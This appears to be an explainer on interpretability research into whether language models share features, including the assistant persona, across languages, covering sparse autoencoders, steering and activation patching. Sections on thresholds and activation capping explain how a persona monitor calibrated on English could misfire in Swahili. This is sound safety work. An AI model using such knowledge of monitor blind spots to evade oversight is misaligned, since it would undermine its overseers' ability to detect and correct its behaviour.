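# How language models represent themselves as an assistant across languages

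## What it means for a language model to share a feature across languages

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a special character. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of documents, after which it can continue text from almost any kind of speaker. They then train it to answer as one speaker, a helpful AI assistant. Both the documents and the questions people ask the assistant are in many languages.

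When a user asks for advice in English and then again in Swahili, the model might use a single representation of the assistant for both answers, which other parts of the network express in the right language. It might instead have learned a separate assistant from the text of each language, or something in between. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, point out that researchers have almost always measured the assistant persona in English and assumed that the result carries over, even though models behave less safely in languages with little text online. A monitor or correction that engineers calibrate on English could fail in those languages.

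### Four things "I, the assistant" can mean

In its plainest sense, "the assistant" is a role in a conversation. A chat model receives the whole conversation as one string of tokens, and a fixed format, the chat template, marks each message as coming from the system (the developer's instructions), the user or the assistant. The assistant is whoever has the turn with that label. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates this meaning by placing the same text, which the model need not have written, in an Assistant message, a User message and a System message, so that only the role differs. The paper uses the term "self-index" for an internal mark that distinguishes the Assistant version from the others. The template's role markers are normally the same in every language, which gives some reason to expect the role to be shared across languages but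 doesn't guarantee it.

The assistant is also a character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of many personas a model can produce, and the one it returns to by default. A model told to answer as a pirate changes character but keeps the assistant's role, because it still writes in the assistant's turn. It is also easier to see how the character could differ by language than how the role could. Yoo and colleagues suggest that a model may learn different versions of the persona if documents in one language describe AI systems differently from documents in another. They could not test this because they did not have access to the training data.

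The first-person pronoun "I" is a grammatical word that appears in users' messages and novels as often as in assistants' replies, and many languages let speakers drop it. Still, its use is linked to the assistant role. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) compared eight open instruction-trained models of up to 9 billion parameters with and without the chat template. The models produced more disclaimers like "I'm just an AI" and fewer statements like "I feel" with the template than without it.

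The product name, such as Claude or ChatGPT, comes last. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent Claude and OpenAI models, with no system prompt, which model they were. They identified their family correctly but could not tell which tier or version they were, such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5. So a model can stay consistently in the assistant character while getting its own name partly wrong.

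Each of these may be shared across languages to a different degree, so evidence about one does not settle the others. For example, a model could mark its own turn the same way in every language and still have a different persona in Swahili.

### Layers, features and the tools that find them

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at each token's position and adds to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Within a layer, attention moves information between token positions, while the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes information at each position using simple units called neurons. The model's activations are the numbers it computes in these steps for a given text.

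A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it can represent a concept as a direction spread over many neurons. This is possible because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. A feature is a pattern of activity of this kind that responds to one interpretable thing, such as "small size" or "text is in French".

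To find features, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation vector, b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active, which is zero for most features. An encoder computes the strengths from x, and a decoder adds up the directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total feature activity, and the second penalty keeps the number of active features small. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of up to about 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction captured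 at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many of the features responded to the same concept in several languages. However, the dictionary was far from a complete inventory, and about 65% of the features in the largest SAE never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network but doesn't show how one feature leads to another. To trace those connections, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to replace the MLPs. Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. When the largest CLT for a small 18-layer model replaced its MLPs, the model gave the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts.

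Researchers can use a CLT to draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the candidate outputs and the reconstruction errors, and its edges show how much each node contributed to another. An algorithm then prunes the graph to the nodes that mattered most for the output. The pruned graph is a hypothesis about the model, which researchers test by changing features in the original model and observing the effect. The graph doesn't show why attention moved information where it did. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

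Researchers disagree about whether the neuron, the feature or the direction is the best unit of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues for studying neurons directly. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that this can guarantee a complete picture, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

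### Directions and steering

Much of the work on how models represent the assistant finds directions without using a dictionary of features. Researchers collect activations in two conditions, average each set and subtract one average from the other. The resulting vector points in a direction that separates the conditions, and whatever the two sets share, such as the subject of the questions, largely cancels out.

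Lu and colleagues found the assistant persona this way. They wrote 275 roles, among them consultant, ghost and bard, with five system prompts for each, and put the same 240 questions to the model under every prompt. A second language model judged whether each response fully played its role. For the default state they used the same questions with no role to play. Averaging over the tokens of the responses gave one vector per role and one for the default, and the final step was

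Assistant Axis = mean default activation − mean of the fully role-playing vectors.

The positive end of this axis is the assistant pole.

Researchers compare two directions a and b using cosine similarity, (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Cosine similarity is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In 5,000 dimensions, two directions drawn at random almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even a cosine of 0.4 indicates that two directions have something substantial in common. Angles can make directions seem less similar than they are, since a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

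Steering tests whether a direction affects a model's behavior. While the model runs, researchers replace the activation h at some layer with h + αv, where v is the direction scaled to length one and α sets the strength and sign of the push. When Lu and colleagues pushed away from the assistant pole, models became more likely to identify as other entities. Maczan found a direction for the disclaimer voice in three models. Adding it made models without a chat template produce disclaimers as if the template were there. As a control, adding a random direction of the same size had little effect. The control is needed because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a model somehow.

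### Four tests of sharing, and how they can disagree

"The model shares this feature across languages" can mean that the same features become active in both languages, that directions measured separately in each language are parallel, that an intervention derived from one language works in another, or that activations from both languages lie at the same place along a direction. Some of these can be true of a model when others are not.

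Lindsey and colleagues measured shared activity by recording which features became active anywhere in a paragraph and in its translation, then dividing the number active in both by the number active in either. This ratio is called the intersection over union. In an invented example, an English paragraph activates features 3, 8, 12, 17, 21 and 30, and its Swahili translation activates 3, 8, 12, 21, 44, 57 and 60. Four features appear in both lists and nine appear in at least one, so the ratio is 4/9, or 0.44. Because some features are active on nearly any text, this ratio needs to be compared with the ratio for an unrelated Swahili paragraph. If that paragraph activates 3, 44, 57, 71, 80 and 92, it has one feature in common with the English list out of eleven in total, for a ratio of 0.09. The gap between 0.44 and 0.09 is the evidence that the English paragraph and its translation share features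 because of their common meaning.

A ratio like this doesn't identify which features overlap. If feature 30 in the example were the one for the assistant, the ratio would still be 0.44, even though the feature that matters here would be missing from the Swahili list. An active feature may also have little effect on the output. In their attribution graphs, Lindsey and colleagues found features that were active on every translation of a prompt but important to the output on only some of them.

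The cosine similarity between two directions depends on the strength of each feature as well as its presence. If the assistant direction in both languages consists of the same two features, at right angles to each other, with strengths 3 and 1 in English and 1 and 3 in Swahili, the cosine similarity is only 0.6. Each direction is also estimated from a finite sample of responses, so noise will keep the cosine between two estimates of the same direction below 1. The similarity between languages should therefore be compared with the similarity between two independent runs in the same language, which Yoo and colleagues obtained by running the English extraction twice.

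Researchers need to intervene on the model to show that it uses what the languages have in common, since neither comparison shows this. Lindsey and colleagues took features for "antonym" and "synonym" from English prompts, replaced the antonym features with the synonym ones while the model worked on a French or Chinese prompt, and got a synonym in the prompt's language. This is causal evidence, but such a transfer can succeed at some strength even when the languages use different directions. If the English and Swahili directions have a cosine of 0.6, a push of strength α along the English one still moves the activation 0.6α along the Swahili one. A stronger push makes up the shortfall, but it also moves the activation further perpendicular to the Swahili direction, which may have other effects. A more informative experiment compares the English direction with the language's own at equal strength,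 and both with a random one.

Position is the easiest of the four to overlook, because cosine similarity doesn't measure it. The position of an activation h along a direction v is its projection, h · v. A direction is the difference between two averages, so two languages can share a direction even if both averages lie elsewhere in one of them. Position matters when someone sets a threshold, for example to flag replies that have left the assistant persona, or to apply what Lu and colleagues call activation capping, which raises any projection that falls below a chosen floor.

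A second invented example shows the problem. In it, activations have only two coordinates. The first tracks how assistant-like a reply is, and the second varies with the language of the text.

| Language | Mean when role-playing | Default state | Assistant direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (2, 2) | (8, 2) | (6, 0) |
| Swahili | (1, 7) | (5, 7) | (4, 0) |

The English and Swahili assistant directions both point along the first coordinate, so their cosine similarity is exactly 1. Steering should transfer too, since adding to the first coordinate moves either language from role-playing towards its own default. An engineer who has looked only at English might set a threshold of 6, two thirds of the way from the English role-playing mean to the English default of 8. The Swahili default is 5, so a monitor using this threshold would report ordinary Swahili answers as departures from the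 assistant, and a cap would needlessly raise each of them by 1. The equivalent threshold for Swahili is 1 + ⅔ × 4, or about 3.7, which is below the Swahili default. Had the Swahili values all been higher, the English threshold would have let real role-playing through.

Yoo and colleagues found such a misfire in a real model, though the directions also differed in that case. A mismatch in position alone may mean that the persona is weaker in one language, or only that the language's activations are smaller or shifted overall. In the second case, the threshold needs resetting and the persona may be much the same.

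## How ordinary concepts are shared across languages

Researchers have studied sharing across languages most closely for simple concepts, such as small size, the past tense or the meaning of "lemon". If models represented even these separately in each language, they would probably not share something as complicated as an assistant persona.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

The most detailed example is a circuit that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave the model the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese, ending with an open quotation mark where the opposite of "small" should go. They used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 30 million features to draw an attribution graph for each prompt.

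The graphs divide the task into an operation (find the antonym), an operand (small) and an output language. On the token for "small", early features respond to small size. The words for "opposite" activate antonym features in the middle layers at the final quotation mark. French requires an extra step because the tokenizer splits "contraire" into pieces that the model has to recombine. The antonym and small-size features then activate features that promote words for "large". Separate features activate when the quotation mark opened in French text or the document began in French, and these help select the French word. The Chinese and English prompts have their own versions of these language features.

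Lindsey and colleagues grouped the features in the graphs by function. The groups they considered multilingual contained 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 mattered enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. The count of 20 is a generous measure of sharing and the count of 10 a strict one, because pruning removes a feature from a language's graph even if it falls just below the cut-off. On either count, the three prompts share a substantial part of their computation, but the model relies on the shared features to different degrees in each language.

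The researchers checked that the three parts were real by replacing them one at a time in the original model. They fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

To change the operation from antonym to synonym, Lindsey and colleagues used synonym features from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. The features for saying "large", later in the circuit, became weaker, while earlier features stayed the same. The researchers set the synonym features to 6 times their activation in the English synonym prompt, which is unnaturally strong, but the intervention began to work at about 4 times in all three languages. That similarity is more informative than the success at 6 times, because Chinese should have needed a higher activation if the English features only partly matched the Chinese ones. Lindsey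 and colleagues don't report a comparison with synonym features taken from French or Chinese prompts.

Changing the operand was harder to set up, because many features respond to the word "small" or "hot" but have little effect on the answer. The researchers picked the ones with the most influence on the output, which represented size and temperature. They replaced the size features on "small", "petit" and "小" with the temperature features from an English prompt about "hot". The model then answered with the opposite of "hot" in the language of each prompt.

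In the last swap, the researchers changed only the language. They replaced the early features that detect one language with those that detect another, and the model gave the same answer in the new language. So all three parts can vary independently, at least for this sentence.

The graphs leave out a step in the middle of the circuit. The antonym features seem to work by changing which earlier tokens the attention heads read from, so the graphs show that these features matter but not how the model gets from "small" to "large". The example was also chosen from the minority of prompts on which the method worked well. Lindsey and colleagues saw the same pattern in the other simple multilingual prompts they examined, where shared features carried out the main step, but English appears to be the model's default output language.

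### Which layers share the most

One sentence can't show how common shared features are, so Lindsey and colleagues also measured the intersection over union for whole paragraphs. They had Claude translate paragraphs on a range of topics into French and Chinese, then calculated the ratio for each pair of languages at each layer.

The first and last layers were highly specific to each language, which makes sense because they handle the particular tokens that go in and come out. The middle layers shared much more across languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The increase was especially large for English with Chinese and French with Chinese, the pairs that don't share an alphabet, so larger models may depend less on similar spelling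 to connect words across languages.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that the overlap score rises as texts get longer. One possible reason is that a longer text gives irrelevant features more chances to fire in both languages. Another is that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads. To tell these apart, the researchers compared the first and last sentences of English and French paragraphs, since these sentences are about the same length on average. The last sentences usually overlapped more than the first when the paragraphs were translations of each other, and less when they were unrelated. Both results fit the second explanation. They are preliminary, but they suggest that overlap scores from texts of different lengths shouldn't be compared directly, and that very short prompts may understate how much a model shares across languages.

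Knowing what text the model was trained on would also help. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained their own models on controlled mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, and the other four languages split the rest equally. For each mixture, they trained a 12-layer model with about 178 million parameters on web text and a 4-layer model with about 69 million parameters on translated short stories. They trained another 12-layer model on equal parts of the other four languages, with no English. They also included Llama 3.2 1B, a ready-made model from Meta, for comparison.

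They trained CLTs on these models and scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages. Let p_l be the share of a feature's active text sequences that are in language l. The score is the entropy of these shares:

H = −Σ p_l log p_l

A feature active in only one language scores 0. One equally active in two languages scores log 2 (about 0.69), and one equally active in all five gets the maximum of log 5 (about 1.61).

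In the 12-layer models, the average score, weighted by how often each feature was active, started low, rose in the middle layers and fell towards the output. Llama 3.2 1B had a similar curve. In the 4-layer models, all layers scored about the same. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern appears only above a minimum model size, though the 4-layer models were also trained on a much narrower kind of text.

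A high score means that a feature is active in many languages, but not necessarily that it has the same meaning in all of them. In the earliest layers, Harrasse and colleagues found features that mostly responded to a single token but sometimes also to unrelated ones, probably because the dictionary had too few features for five languages. They reduced the problem by scoring each feature on the 100 sequences that activated it most. The paragraph test handles this better because it compares translations with unrelated text, which isolates the effect of meaning. The two methods have different weaknesses, and both find the most sharing in the middle layers, so the result is fairly convincing for these models.

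This pattern may not hold for every model. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds three different patterns of sharing among five models. In the Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the shared fraction rises steadily with depth.

### How much depends on English

A shared space can develop in the middle layers without English. Harrasse and colleagues trained one model without any English, and its entropy curve had the same rise and fall as the others, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. That model could not have been translating each prompt into English and back.

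The first version of their paper called the shared space a "pivot language". In translation, a pivot is an intermediate language, usually English, that a text is translated into before the target language. The revised version mostly refers to shared multilingual representations. The newer wording fits the evidence better, since the experiments show that languages share features but not that those features form a language.

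English may still affect the shared space. In the revised paper, the features specific to the other languages overlap with English-specific features by about 77% when English is 20% of the training text, and by 84% when it is 90%. In the 20% model, the non-English languages overlap more with one another, by about 89%, but this gap nearly closes as the share of English grows. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the languages converge towards English.

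These percentages are hard to reconcile with the paper's definition, which counts a feature as specific to a language if it is active on at least 3% of tokens and at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature can be specific to two languages only if its sequences are split exactly evenly between them, so the sets for two languages should hardly overlap. Without an explanation of how the percentages were calculated, the entropy curves are much better evidence than the overlap figures.

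Evidence from larger models also suggests that sharing doesn't require a balanced mix of languages in the training text. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compares two models with 8 billion parameters, looking at grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages. Over 90% of the training text for Meta's Llama-3-8B was English, while Aya-23-8B was built specifically for those 23 languages.

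For each concept and language, they trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from the model's activations at layer 16, in the middle of the network. They also trained an SAE on that layer, estimated how much each of its features contributed to the classifier's output, and kept the 32 most influential features for each language. They then measured how much these lists overlapped.

The intersection over union reached 50% for some concepts, which means that two lists of 32 features had about 21 in common. The overlap was larger for concepts that many languages mark, such as number. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. The multilingual features for two different concepts overlapped by only 13.9% on average, so most of the agreement between languages is specific to the concept. Llama and Aya had similar overlap, with few exceptions.

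Brinkmann and colleagues trained the SAEs on mostly English text, which could exaggerate the sharing, because the SAEs had few examples from which to learn features particular to Turkish or Chinese. They also tested how well Llama predicted text in several languages when they replaced its activations with the SAE's reconstruction. On a scale where deleting the activations scores 0% and leaving them intact scores 100%, the reconstruction scored 93% in English and French, but 81% in Chinese. The SAE therefore misses more of what the model does in Chinese, and some of what it misses could be specific to Chinese.

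### One concept or several similar copies

Because overlap between the lists doesn't show that the classifiers depend on the shared features, Brinkmann and colleagues removed features and ran the classifiers again. When they removed every feature that was on the list for at least two languages, the average performance of Llama's classifiers fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%. The classifiers therefore depend mostly on a small group of features shared across many languages.

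The researchers had trained the classifiers themselves, and a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, so they also steered the model while it translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. For each concept, they set one multilingual feature to a multiple of its highest normal activation and checked whether the translation changed, for example from the present tense to the past. Changing a single feature was often enough and usually left the other grammatical concepts unchanged, though for some concepts it often wasn't enough.

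The features were not completely interchangeable between languages, so the researchers had to tune the strength for each concept and language. Some features with a large effect on the classifier had little effect on the text the model produced. This may reflect a difference between recognising a concept and expressing it.

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) used a different kind of experiment to test more directly whether languages use the same representation or several similar ones. The method, activation patching, copies activations from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. The main model was Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Each prompt gave five examples of single-word translations and then a new word to translate.

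In the first experiment, one prompt asked for "book" to be translated from German into Italian, and the other asked for "lemon" to be translated from French into Chinese. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token of the German–Italian prompt into the same place in the French–Chinese one, at one layer at a time. They repeated this with other words, for 200 pairs of prompts in all. The most likely answer depended on the layer:

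| Layer of the copy | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 16 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

The middle row shows the Italian word for "lemon", which neither prompt asked for. The last token carries the output language by layer 12 but the concept only from about layer 16, so a copy made between those layers transfers the language without the concept. This intermediate stage was shorter or weaker in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, so those models may work out the language and the concept closer to the same time. Dumas and colleagues note that a parallel study of factual recall found the concept arriving before the language.

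There are two explanations for this result. The model might have one representation of "book" for all languages, and a way of expressing it in each. It might instead have a German "book", a Russian "book" and so on, with a separate mechanism for translating between each pair of languages. To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for a word across languages. If the representation of a word is the sum of a concept part c and a language part l, then the average over k languages is

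c + (l₁ + l₂ + … + l_k) / k

Averaging across languages preserves the part that represents the concept. If the model represented the concept in an unrelated way for each language, the average would be a mixture it couldn't use.

The researchers ran five prompts that translated the same concept between different language pairs, and averaged the activations at the last token of the word to be translated. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. They then replaced the activations for the word in the French–Chinese prompt with this average, from a chosen layer onwards. When they started at any layer up to 15, the model gave the Chinese word for the concept from the five prompts with high probability, and did so more reliably than when they copied the activations from a single language pair.

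In a control, averaging over five prompts with the same language pair but different example words did not increase the probability, so the benefit came from combining languages and not just from having more prompts. Dumas and colleagues compare combining languages to a majority vote, in which errors particular to one language tend to cancel out. They found the same improvement in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B.

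They also put averaged activations into a prompt asking for a word's definition. The model's definitions were about as close in meaning to the dictionary's as the ones it wrote when given the word normally, or slightly closer. This shows that the averaged representation is useful for more than choosing a single translated word.

The averaging experiment rules out entirely separate concepts for each language, but it doesn't prove that the concepts are identical. If the German and Russian versions of "book" were mostly the same and differed in small ways, the common part would survive the average and the differences would partly cancel, so the result would look much the same as if they were identical. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that concepts and languages may be connected in subtler ways that their experiments can't detect.

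### Where sharing is weaker or untested

Some words seem to depend much less on shared features. Harrasse and colleagues drew attribution graphs for their models and found multilingual groups of features behind content words such as "seasons" and the days of the week, but the circuits for prepositions and determiners (words like "of" and "the") were largely specific to each language. This makes sense because languages differ in which of these words they have and when they use them.

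A model can also have a shared feature but fail to activate it in one of its languages. Harrasse and colleagues asked their models for the opposite of "men" in several languages. In the model trained on 90% English text, most languages activated a group of features for men and women together, but Arabic did not, and the model failed to give the right answer. When the researchers added the missing features, it answered correctly. In models trained on 50% English text or less, the group activated in Arabic without any intervention. The researchers tried a range of strengths for the added features and used the ones that worked, which weakens the evidence. Still, the result suggests that some failures outside English happen because a shared circuit is not active enough, rather than because it is missing.

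The tokenizer seems to be part of the cause. It often splits Arabic words into fragments that mean nothing by themselves, even though Harrasse and colleagues trained it on equal amounts of each language. The early layers have to reassemble the words, and the more a language's words were split, the more weakly its tokens connected to the relevant features.

Different writing systems may also make it harder for languages to share concepts. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found that writing the same Hindi sentences in Latin letters activated a largely different set of language-associated units. But these units indicate which language a text is in, so the finding doesn't show that features for concepts such as size or gender also differ by script.

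The concepts in these experiments are also among the easiest to share. Dumas and colleagues drew theirs from a list of 200 things that can be pictured, such as a lemon, which is much the same in every language. They did not test concepts specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that even a common concept may have different connotations in different languages, so a single representation of it could introduce bias. The character of an AI assistant may be more like these harder cases, since it depends on how people write about AI.

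Finally, most of the evidence comes from languages with a lot of text online. Lindsey and colleagues used English, French and Chinese, and Harrasse and colleagues added German and Arabic. Brinkmann and colleagues studied 23 languages, including Hindi, Indonesian, Ukrainian and Vietnamese, but none from sub-Saharan Africa. Models have seen far less text in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba, so these languages could share fewer features with English or activate the shared ones less reliably.

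## Which features stay tied to one language, and how English is favoured

A model that used one feature for "large" in every language would still have to choose between English "large" and French "grand" when it wrote the word, so some of its features have to be specific to particular languages. If the features that represent the assistant are among them, a persona learned mostly in English could be weaker in other languages.

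### Finding the features of a single language

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched for such features in Llama 3.2 1B with a method called SAE-LAPE. They ran the model on text in 15 languages and used publicly available SAEs for each layer's MLP output. For every feature they calculated p_k, the share of tokens in language k on which the feature was active. They scaled these shares to sum to 1, giving p′_k, and calculated the entropy, H = −Σ p′_k ln p′_k, as Harrasse and colleagues did for their CLT features. To count as specific to one language, a feature had to be active on more than 10% of that language's tokens and in at least 98% of its example texts. Its share of active tokens in every other language also had to be less than half its share in that language.

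Suppose a feature is active on 60% of German tokens, 20% of Dutch tokens and none in the other languages. Scaled to sum to 1, these rates become 0.75 and 0.25, which gives an entropy of about 0.56, out of a maximum of about 2.71 for 15 languages. The Dutch rate is only a third of the German rate, so the feature counts as German. If it were active on 35% of Dutch tokens, it would count as shared by German and Dutch.

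Of about two million features, 540 were specific to one language, most of them in the middle to late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early to middle layers. Other researchers have found the earliest layers highly specific to each language. The frequency rule may explain the difference, because an early feature for a single French word is specific to French but active on too few tokens to pass it.

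The same rule makes some of the labels doubtful. Andrylie and colleagues describe several Korean features as recognising King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, but a feature active in 98% of Korean texts must respond to much more than that. A language model wrote the labels, mainly from the examples that activated each feature most strongly, so they can miss what a feature does at lower activations.

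To test whether the features affect the model, the researchers added or subtracted all of a language's features at once, at every token and across the layers. They measured perplexity, which rises when a model predicts text less well. Subtracting a language's features at a fifth of their maximum activation raised perplexity mainly in that language. Adding them at the same strength had little effect on that language but could badly disrupt the others. English features seemed to matter less than those of other languages. The researchers suspect that English features are narrower because English dominates the training data of both the model and the SAEs. Many English features would therefore not be active often enough to pass the frequency rule.

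Adding the features also changed the language of text that the model wrote without a prompt. In one case, the unmodified model produced a question about Python code. With the German features added, it still wrote the code in Python but put a German sentence inside it. Stronger steering switched the language more often and produced more incoherent text.

Harrasse and colleagues found similar features in the final layers of their own models. When they set one language's features to zero and added another's, the model ranked words in the new language higher as possible next tokens, although getting exactly the right word usually took further changes. The dominant language had fewer of these features than the others. That would make sense if the model produces English by default.

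### When a model commits to a language

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, looked for the layers at which a model determines what language to write in and what to say. They used sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, such as well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into English. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time. They used base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants.

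A copied activation might help because it carries the sentence's meaning, or only because it carries the instruction to write in a certain language. To separate the two, Qian and Scherrer compared the activation from the same sentence with three alternatives that lack that sentence's content: the activation from a different sentence, the average activation over all successful prompts, and the average difference between successful and failing prompts, which they added to the existing activation.

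In Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, the copies did almost nothing before layer 15. From layer 15 on, if the successful prompt asked for English and the failing one for another language, the output switched to English. The researchers scored the output from 0 to 100 with chrF++, which measures how much its characters and words overlap with the correct English translation. Copying the activation improved the score by 8 points at layer 15 and by 28.5 at layer 16. At layer 16, an activation from a different sentence also improved it by 28.5, and the two averages improved it slightly more, so the last token there carries information about which language to use but no content that the model can use.

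Content arrived one layer later, at layer 17. When both prompts asked for the same language, so that the output language could not switch, copying the activation from the right sentence at that layer improved the translation, and copying one from a wrong sentence made it worse. The effect was clearer in a reading test, which used multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. Copying from the correct run gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying from a different question never gave accuracy much above the 25% expected from guessing.

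The choice between closely related languages came last, at around layer 24. Even there, copying the activation rarely changed the output. At most 12% of outputs switched between Swedish and Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, and 8% between Ukrainian and Russian, compared with 68–94% of outputs when the new language was English. The order was the same in all three models:

| Model | Number of layers | Switch to English | Content | Choice between related languages | Advantage of the right sentence over a wrong one at the content layer (chrF++) |
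|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 | 4.43 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 | 3.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 | 2.06 |

The stages are less distinct in Llama, where the switch to English happens gradually over layers 10 to 13. Dumas and colleagues had also found that language came before the concept in Llama 2. But each copy changes only one token at one layer, so a failure to switch between Swedish and Nynorsk could mean that the model encodes the choice of language at other tokens.

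Qian and Scherrer describe the first stage as a default to English. The copying experiment alone can't establish that, because the successful prompts in that comparison asked for English. It does show that a request for English takes effect earlier and more reliably than a request for one of two similar languages.

### Do models think in English?

Researchers have disagreed for several years about whether a multilingual model works in English internally and translates at the end. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) gives some of the strongest evidence that it does. The paper studies four models with the logit lens, which applies a model's final step to the residual stream at a middle layer to show which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

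While Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the logit lens showed the English words for "water", "lake" and "sun" before the French ones. Small grammatical words appeared without an English version first. The researchers had each model write 720 sentences and counted how often the English equivalent of a word appeared in the middle layers. For Chinese, the proportion was 71% in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, the model trained on the widest range of languages.

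Lindsey and colleagues concluded instead that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a multilingual representation, with English as only the default output. The multilingual features in the antonym circuit had stronger direct connections to English words than to words in other languages. To produce a French word, the model relied more on additional features that promote a particular word in a particular language. English quotation marks also activated features that blocked other features from suppressing the English word "large".

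The stronger connections to English words can explain the logit lens results even if the concepts themselves are not English. Suppose that a shared feature for large size adds 3 to the score of "large" and 1 to the score of "grand", and that a French feature in a later layer adds 4 to "grand". "Large" ends with a score of 3 and "grand" with 5, so the model writes "grand". A logit lens placed before the French feature would show "large", even though the shared feature is equally active in both languages.

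Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same activations in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to test how much the choice of method affects the result. The logit lens found much more English than a method that learns where each language's activations usually lie and matches a new activation to the closest language. The difference was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. Neither method is neutral, because the logit lens depends on how strongly features connect to English words, while the other method learns from activations on text in each language and so tends to detect the language of the input. Bayazit and colleagues point out that there is no known correct answer to check either method against.

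Schut and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't rely on the logit lens. They steered models towards topics such as animals, using directions calculated from sentences in different languages. Directions from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. The researchers argue that directions from every language should work equally well in a truly universal space.

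That would follow only if the directions were equally accurate. A model that has read mostly English may activate a shared feature more strongly and consistently on English text, so English sentences would give a better estimate of the same direction. The directions for a concept had fairly high cosine similarity across languages, although part of each was specific to its language. Facts also seemed to be shared. When the researchers blended the activations for "the capital of Canada" in two languages, the model usually still named the right city, and only the language of the answer changed.

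"Thinking in English" can mean either that the concepts belong to English or that shared concepts are easier to activate from English text and to express in English words. The second meaning is better supported. For example, Harrasse and colleagues found a shared space in a model they trained without English. The findings could also be reconciled if a model encodes a concept in a shared form but doesn't use that form when it writes, a possibility that Schut and colleagues suggest and Brinkmann and colleagues also discuss.

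### When a new fact stays in one language

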